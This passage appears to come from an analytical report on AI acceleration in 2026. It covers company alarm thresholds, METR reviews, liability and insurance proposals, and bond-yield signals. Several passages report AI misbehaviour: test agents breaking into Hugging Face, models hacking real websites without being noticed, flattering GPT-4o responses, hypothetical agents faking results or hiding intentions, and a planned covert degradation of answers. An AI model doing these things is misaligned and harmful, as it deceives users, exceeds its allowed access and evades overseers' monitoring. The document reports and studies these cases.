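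Other people changed their forecasts in November too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who made the case for gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Cotra wrote that METR's findings point to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. Many of these people were reacting to the same report, so their new forecasts do not independently confirm it. If METR's estimate for Anthropic turns out to be too high, many of the forecast dates will become later.

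## Alarm thresholds and whether they worked

Several forecasters changed their forecast dates within days of METR's report on Anthropic, but a warning helps only if the people who can act on it do. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that they probably would not, even if the evidence became strong.

Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only one in ten did. People look around to see whether others are worried, while the others are trying to look calm. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets everyone in the building know that the others have heard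 it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He expected no equivalent for advanced AI, because experts would keep disagreeing about what each new result meant until very late. Even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, three years before he produced one in Chicago.

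Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups often get out of this kind of paralysis without an alarm, for instance as evidence builds up and people discuss it. Her claim has some historical support. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. But the ban came four years after chemists first described the danger, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time for concern to spread.

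AI companies have tried to build an alarm by deciding in advance on a threshold for some measured quantity and saying what they will do when they reach it. The aim is to avoid a last-minute argument about whether to worry.

### What the companies promised

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. AI would reach the lower level when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level when it dramatically accelerated progress. At the time, Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as effective training compute growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the upper level required roughly thousandfold growth in one year.

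The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose latest version took effect in July. AI can now meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for progress to double, and it has several conditions:

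- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, as opposed to more staff or chips, so that further acceleration seems likely.

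Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the combined gain would be 81-fold in a year.

Once AI meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test Claude's tendencies systematically and publish reports that outsiders review. None of these measures requires the company to slow down.

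Anthropic has a more demanding list of standards for the industry as a whole. For example, developers should be able to argue convincingly that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if its rivals do not. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but without the commitment, crossing an alarm threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop.

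The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set similar thresholds. Both frameworks have a lower and a higher level.

| Company and level | What AI has to do | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers, or plausibly double the pace of progress | Security projects, logging, tests of Claude, public reports |
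| OpenAI, "High" | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
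| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

OpenAI makes the strongest promise but ties it to the alarm that would go off last. It accurately calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. If the company took three months to confirm that pace, it would make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate in the meantime. The other test for the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but only if someone can recognise such an agent. Tests of research judgement such as TASTE are still too small for that.

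### How Anthropic reached its threshold

Of the three companies, Anthropic is the first known to have declared that a threshold of this kind had been met. The process took most of 2026.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a field, supported it. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, and wrote a second version,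 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover Anthropic's planned corrections.

Outside testing was also inconclusive. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results fitted the existing trend, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended task.

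Anthropic then changed the threshold. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He worried more about the habit of changing it. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected any leading company to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. In his view, companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

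The August report covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that Anthropic was fairly sure AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI was a key reason the faster pace had continued.

The same report revealed an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, Anthropic's general capability index. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the older Mythos Preview. A threshold based on general capability could miss a model that is only slightly better overall but much better at the work that drives the feedback loop.

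Over the next three months, the company's public position moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | In the first version of its share-offering document, Anthropic warns that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | An amended version adds that this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
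| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 6 November | Cotra writes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new model Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. It was not accusing Anthropic of hiding a crossing. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

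Cotra concluded that METR's estimate for October met the policy's conditions, because the pace had about doubled and AI was probably the main reason. But her comparison overlooks a difference in baselines. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained stretch. If Anthropic's best three generations before AI's help improved 20 per cent faster than that average, a pace twice METR's baseline would be only about 1.7 times the policy's. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's findings and still disagree with Cotra about whether Anthropic had met the policy's conditions.

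Four days later, Anthropic settled the question on different grounds, which Zinner quotes as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The decisions about Mythos 5.2 and about the company could therefore differ by a day without contradicting each other.

### Did the alarm work?

There is a good case that it did. The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, so the company did not have to wait for proof from a finished model. It made the declaration while preparing to sell shares, when admitting that people "may lose visibility" into parts of its research could have put off investors. It had also given METR the data needed to contradict it. Anthropic had not changed the threshold again either, though Mowshowitz's prediction might suggest it would. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

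The case against counting Anthropic's declaration as a working alarm is that few people were likely to notice it. AP (2026) and others made METR's finding of a doubled pace national news on the day it came out. Anthropic made its declaration by changing a paragraph about risks in a long legal document, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not explain which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the evidence it had redacted from METR's report. By Yudkowsky's standard this was barely an alarm, because most people who might have reacted did not know about the declaration, or that anyone else knew.

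The response was also unclear. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The point of choosing a response in advance is to finish that evaluation before the threshold is met. Some of the promised measures, such as logging all critical development work, may well have been under way, but Anthropic did not commit in the declaration to anything new by a particular date.

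Much of the trouble comes from Anthropic's choice to track the rate of progress. A rate depends on the difference between capability scores at different times, so errors in the scores matter more for the rate than for the scores themselves. Suppose a company's score has been rising by 16 points a year and the pace doubles to 32. If each model's score has a typical random error of 2 points, the difference between two models' scores has a typical error of about 2.8. After three months, the company is only 4 points ahead of its old trend, which could easily be luck. After six months it is 8 points ahead, which probably isn't luck, but by then it has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Working out when the pace changed, ruling out other causes and writing the report all take more time.

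The threshold of 2 falls well within the range around METR's estimate, which runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. When the evidence is this uncertain, whether a company declares the threshold met depends mostly on the burden of proof. Anthropic has to "determine" that progress has doubled, so doubt delays the alarm. If a plausible doubling were enough, the alarm would have gone off in August, when, according to Brinsa, Anthropic privately considered one plausible.

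A rule like that would produce more false alarms, but how much harm they do depends on the response. Keeping better logs and testing models more thoroughly are worth doing even if progress has sped up only 1.6 times. Halting development is far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. It would therefore make sense to have several thresholds, with less disruptive responses at the early ones. Anthropic similarly writes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it had not added any by July.

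### Indicators that are easier to check

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and four co-authors, argues that benchmarks alone may not reflect how much research companies have automated. It proposes measurements for companies and independent organisations to track, some of which come from ordinary business records. One is the *capital share* of research spending, the part spent on computing rather than people, which should rise as AI takes over researchers' work. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they stop writing code and spend their days checking what AI has written, much of their work has been automated, even if benchmarks don't show it.

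These figures are quicker to collect than a trend in capabilities, but they are easy to misread. Whitfill and Wu found that staff already made up a shrinking share of research costs between 2014 and 2024, when AI did very little of the research, so only a clear break from that trend would indicate automation. Time records are also ambiguous, because people who spend more time reviewing code may have become faster or may just have more bad code to read. The measurements would be much more convincing if several moved together.

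The paper also proposes counting *subversion incidents*, in which an AI system tries to get around the controls on it. Acceleration is more dangerous if people can no longer follow what their systems are doing, and measuring speed doesn't show whether they can. For the same reason, it also proposes checking whether automation speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities.

Companies have little obligation to publish any of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, January 2026) examines how the American and European rules of 2025 treat AI systems that a company uses only internally, and identifies three gaps. Some rules are unclear about whether they apply before a company releases a system. Some require a one-time assessment, although an internal system keeps changing as staff give it new tools and wider permissions. Regulators also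 depend on companies to tell them that a system exists.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to summarize for the state, normally every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But each company decides what to assess and how. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either cover automated AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore comply without disclosing how fast its models were improving.

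That criticism comes from a September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. They ask policymakers to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. The reports could cover the pace of research, how a company decides to expand the use of its research systems, which important decisions those systems influence, and what has gone wrong.

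Confidential reporting would remove much of the conflict over Anthropic's redactions, because a regulator could see the forecasts for future models without passing them on to rivals. Standard definitions would stop each company from choosing its own baseline. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research, though Chan and colleagues do not specify the cutoff.

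Besides reports, they suggest that independent evaluators could test systems before companies start using them internally, or work inside the companies permanently, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. An on-site inspector could notice a change within weeks, while a quarterly report might not reveal it for months.

Even an excellent report is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare options such as pausing particular research workloads in data centres, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except its favourite. That risk is a good reason to write the rules before anyone knows which company will be ahead when the alarm goes off.

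### After a warning shot

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI called the event a warning shot. Unlike the slow rise in the pace of research, the break-in was easy for anyone to understand, and it led to some quick changes.

Anthropic reviewed its own records and, according to Mowshowitz, found 141,006 occasions in one set of tests when its models had unintended internet access. In three incidents, the models had hacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed any of this at the time, which weakens its argument in the August report that monitoring would probably catch a model doing serious harm. The review was still useful, because a failure at one company exposed a similar failure at another. Chan and colleagues used the break-in to support their case for testing some research systems on networks with no outside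 connection.

Outside reviewers also gained better terms that autumn, although there is no sign that the break-in was the reason. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

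These changes mostly concern containment and access, and none limits how fast a company may automate its research. Yet Cotra considers METR's finding about the pace of research much bigger news about AI risk than the break-in. The break-in would have been hard to keep quiet because it had a victim outside the company. Faster research has no such victim, so outsiders will usually hear about it only if the company chooses to tell them or the law requires it to.

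## Whether markets will handle the problems

Inspectors and reporting rules would matter less if companies already had strong enough reasons to prevent harm. A company with a faulty product loses customers, pays damages and faces higher insurance premiums, so it normally fixes the fault without government prompting. Faults in today's AI seem to fit this pattern. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer about a refund policy that doesn't exist, the shop complains to the supplier and can switch to a rival's model the same week. Gradual release also helps, because companies encounter each new kind of fault while the damage is still small.

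Robin Hanson, who expects many small advances rather than one sudden takeoff, argued in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts that people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form before they try to deal with it. According to the summary in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, and doubts that anything big needs coordinating in advance. By waiting ten years, a charity that earns 3 per cent a year above inflation would also have about a third more money to spend, and would know which problems turned out to be real. Hanson allowed that there could be exceptions, and the dispute is mostly about whether AI is one.

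For most products this is a good argument. It depends on five conditions:

- Somebody notices the harm.
- They can trace it to the company that caused it.
- The people who suffer it can make the company pay, for example by leaving or suing.
- The company or a court can undo the harm, or at least compensate for it.
- The company can repair the fault faster than the damage grows.

A condition can also be only partly met. Suppose a $7 million fix would prevent $10 million of harm, but victims can trace the harm to the company only half the time. The company expects to pay $5 million, so it saves money by not fixing the fault.

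### How firms, courts and insurers responded

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good example of quick correction. The new version flattered users so heavily that it praised bad ideas and encouraged rash decisions. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. The fault was easy to see, it clearly came from OpenAI, and restoring the old version took little work.

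However, OpenAI's wish to please customers had also helped cause the fault. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with users had gone well, so OpenAI went ahead. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Customers punish faults that annoy them, so they are less likely to punish moderate flattery, which annoys few people.

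Courts are much slower. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for the purposes of her claims. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November and agreed to settle in January 2026. Legal and public pressure changed the product, but nearly two years after a death that no payment could reverse.

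Insurers could act earlier by charging careless companies more, but they set premiums largely from past claims, and AI has a short record. They also worry that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. An exclusion gives the customer a reason to be careful, but removes the insurer's reason to find out which AI systems are safe.

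Commercial pressure has also worked against a safeguard meant to slow self-improvement. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective at some AI research tasks without telling users. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Anthropic dropped the policy after widespread protests. The customers had a fair complaint, because researchers need to know when an answer is deliberately bad. The safeguard also did not slow Anthropic's own research. But the people who might have gained from slower progress were mostly not customers for this kind of work, so they could not put pressure on Anthropic by threatening to cancel.

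### When the strongest systems stay inside the company

In an intelligence explosion, a company would use its best systems for its own research before selling them, and might not sell them at all. No customer could then notice a fault, and nobody outside the company could trace a later harm to a decision made in an internal training run.

Some market discipline would remain, because the company would be its own customer. An agent that fakes experimental results wastes expensive chips, so its developer has a strong reason to stop it. Developers also have a strong reason to stop agents from breaking into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because the victim can sue. A company would have much less reason to look for a fault that did not slow its research. For example, a model that worked well but hid its intentions would look like a success on every measure that affects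 profits.

Faster progress would also weaken the last condition. If progress were ten times as fast, the 23 months between the death in Florida and the settlement would contain about 19 years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's financial case for waiting would be weaker too, because a charity that waits one year gains only 3 per cent.

The losses could also exceed what any company can pay. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the damages it would owe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

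Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its share offering. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, about seven times that valuation. Suppose a company of that size has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing such a disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1.4 billion a year. They would refuse to spend $2 billion a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would spare the public five times that amount in expected harm.

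*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines several other reasons why AI companies might take too little care, including the race for market share and the chance that the industry is too big to fail. Another is that safety research has large upfront costs and also benefits rivals. If a company spends $100 million on a method that saves each of five companies, including itself, $30 million, the industry gains $50 million but the inventor loses $70 million unless the others contribute. The industry's reputation presents the same problem, because one careless company's accident would hurt the reputation of every company.

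### Changing what companies have to pay

Many people who accept these objections reply that lawmakers can change the rules. In most accidents, a victim has to prove that the other side was careless. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, Hanson suggests applying *strict liability* to runaway AI, as courts already do with dynamite and pet tigers. The company would pay for the harm however careful it had been, which makes sense when nobody can say what proper care looks like. He would also require developers to carry insurance, and add *punitive damages*, payments beyond the victim's loss, to make up for harms that escape any penalty.

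His formula is:

damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the actual harm, and N is how many of eight warning features contributed to it. These features include deception, negligent monitoring, large changes in the AI's values, and theft. Lawmakers choose the minimum M and the multiplier F. With M at $5 million and F at 2, an incident that did $10 million of harm and involved four of these features would cost the company $240 million. One weakness is that the list also includes the AI being agentic, having a wide range of tasks, and improving itself. The first two now describe most leading systems, and the third arguably does too, so with F at 2, those three alone would multiply the damages for an ordinary accident by eight.

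The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that courts can't enforce damages after a catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the legal system might no longer function. It proposes that courts instead impose punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

In the earlier example, shareholders escape $8.6 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm each year. If there are a hundred near misses for every catastrophe, the company has a near miss about once in ten years, and damages of about $86 billion each time would close the gap. A company worth $1.4 trillion could pay that. But if there are only five near misses for every catastrophe, the damages would have to be about $1.7 trillion each time, which is more than the company is worth. The method therefore works for dangers that give many small warnings, but rapid self-improvement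 might give only a few, close together.

Liability also depends on courts learning about the near miss. A company facing an $86 billion charge for an incident on its own computers has a strong reason to keep quiet, so reporting would have to be mandatory.

Compulsory insurance would bring in another party with money at stake. A LessWrong post, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes that the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. It argues that whoever carries the financial risk would study it more carefully. Its author at first thought Hanson's rules amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, and they could still have that effect if no insurer offered a policy. The insurers' recent exclusions make this a serious possibility, though a government could offer the cover itself.

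*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes a narrower scheme that would apply strict liability only to some AI harms, require insurance only for certain uses, and possibly relax the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. It too proposes punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody can insure.

These reforms would probably help with accidents that leave a victim, a record of what happened and a company that can pay damages. They also work in advance, because a company that expects to owe huge damages will take more care today. But legislators or judges would have to act before the acceleration, so anyone who relies on these reforms cannot also claim that markets need no special effort from government.

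### Interest rates as a forecast

Markets might still be useful as a source of warning. Investors have money at stake, and if they expected an intelligence explosion, they would change what they buy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the clearest sign would be a rise in *real interest rates*, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. The standard formula is:

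r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer having something now to having it later, and σ (sigma) measures how willing they are to shift their spending between years. In the growth models, r and σ stand for different quantities.

With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of 31 per cent. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and many would rather borrow, so lenders can charge much more. Expecting extinction also raises the rate, through ρ, because money in 2036 has no value to people who expect to be dead by then.

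Few investors would be certain of either outcome, so the rate should depend on how likely they think it is. Here is what the same assumptions imply for a bond that makes a single payment after ten years:

| What investors expect | Real yield |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1% a year throughout | 2.0% |
| A 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | 3.6% |
| A 20% chance of extinction within ten years | 4.3% |
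| A certain jump to 30% growth after five years | 15.7% |

A one-in-five chance of an explosion thus adds less than two percentage points, which other causes could easily produce or hide.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth. In survey forecasts from 89 countries, higher expected growth also went with higher rates. None of these countries expected growth of 30 per cent, so the evidence covers only a small part of the range that matters. Share prices are harder to interpret, because expected growth could raise them while expected catastrophe would lower them. Even the effect of growth alone is unclear, since higher interest rates make future profits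 less valuable today.

In their original blog post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the formula, yields should have risen if the new models made investors expect faster growth. Instead, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

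Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good rather than bad news about AI progress if forecasters on the site Metaculus then expected general AI sooner. The fall in yields was concentrated around these good-news releases. It remained when they removed any one, two or three of the releases, and when they controlled for other economic news.

Taken literally, the formula implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty lasting revisions of that size would cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when investors were putting so much money into AI over the same years. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and they say they can't determine from their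 data why yields fell.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* also finds little evidence for the popular view that AI will push up the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, it finds that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones.

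Inequality is one of several reasons yields could fall even while investors expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca on his model of an economy in which AI can automate most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out and save more. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), finds that rates instead rise early, because households race to build up wealth before AI arrives.

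Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make U.S. government debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Uncertainty could also lower yields, because people who can't tell whether AI will enrich or ruin them may save more. In Chow and colleagues' extended formula, uncertainty lowers the interest rate by half the variance of growth when σ is 1. If AI raised expected growth by two percentage points and the standard deviation of growth from almost zero to 20 points, the two effects on the rate would cancel.

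Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different kinds of growth. The kind matters because it affects how much people save. If AI only gave people more of what they already have, they would soon want little more of it and would save less. If it kept inventing things worth waiting for, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, they might keep saving even as they got richer. Chow and colleagues accept that growth need not raise rates in the second case, although expected extinction still would.

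### Real yields in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen a good deal. In early December, ten-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded 2.95 per cent above inflation (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If the rate would be 2 per cent without AI, the assumptions behind the table imply about a 12 per cent chance of a growth explosion.

AI probably explains much less than that. In October, Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) reported that about 80 per cent of a panel of finance experts, weighted by their confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reported that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. The ordinary ten-year yield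 rose from about 4.3 per cent early in the year to 5.1 per cent in mid-October. A fifth of that rise is about 0.16 percentage points, which would correspond to only about a 2 per cent chance of an explosion.

AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies borrow so much to build data centres. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Governments were borrowing heavily too, with an American deficit of about $1.9 trillion. A Reuters column cites forecasts from Barclays and the Institute of International Finance that the AI boom will help keep real rates higher than in the 2010s. Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated how AI will affect interest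 rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

Falls in AI shares offer a rough test of the borrowing explanation, with mixed results. In mid-October, yields dropped as investors moved out of AI shares and into bonds. But Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that a bigger sell-off in early November had essentially no effect on long-term yields. He concluded that government deficits, rather than AI, were keeping them high. That is reasonable evidence against the borrowing explanation, although investors who feared new limits on data centres may have expected borrowing by companies to fall only gradually.

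### Why a price might give no warning

In an intelligence explosion, the most important evidence would be inside a few companies, and ordinary bond traders could not react to it because they would not have it. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the narrow abilities that drive AI research could improve well before broad abilities do. Expected economic growth might then hardly change early in an acceleration, even if investors could see the acceleration happening.

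Traders who correctly expect an explosion may not profit much from it either. Suppose one bets against ten-year bonds. If real yields rise from 3 to 6 per cent, a bond with a single payment loses about a quarter of its value, and the trader makes a large profit. But this requires other investors to change their minds while money is still useful. If they never do, the trader pays to maintain the bet every year and cannot collect after a catastrophe. The few people who expect an explosion therefore have less reason to bet enough to move the price than they would with an ordinary forecast.

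METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled is the strongest public evidence of acceleration so far. It came out on 5 November, in the same week as the share sell-off that Brooks studied. Several forecasters brought forward their dates for superhuman AI research, but long-term bond yields barely moved, so someone watching only the bond market that week would have missed the news. The fear of regulation may have cancelled out the effect of faster progress on yields, or bond investors may have thought the finding irrelevant to the next ten years of growth.
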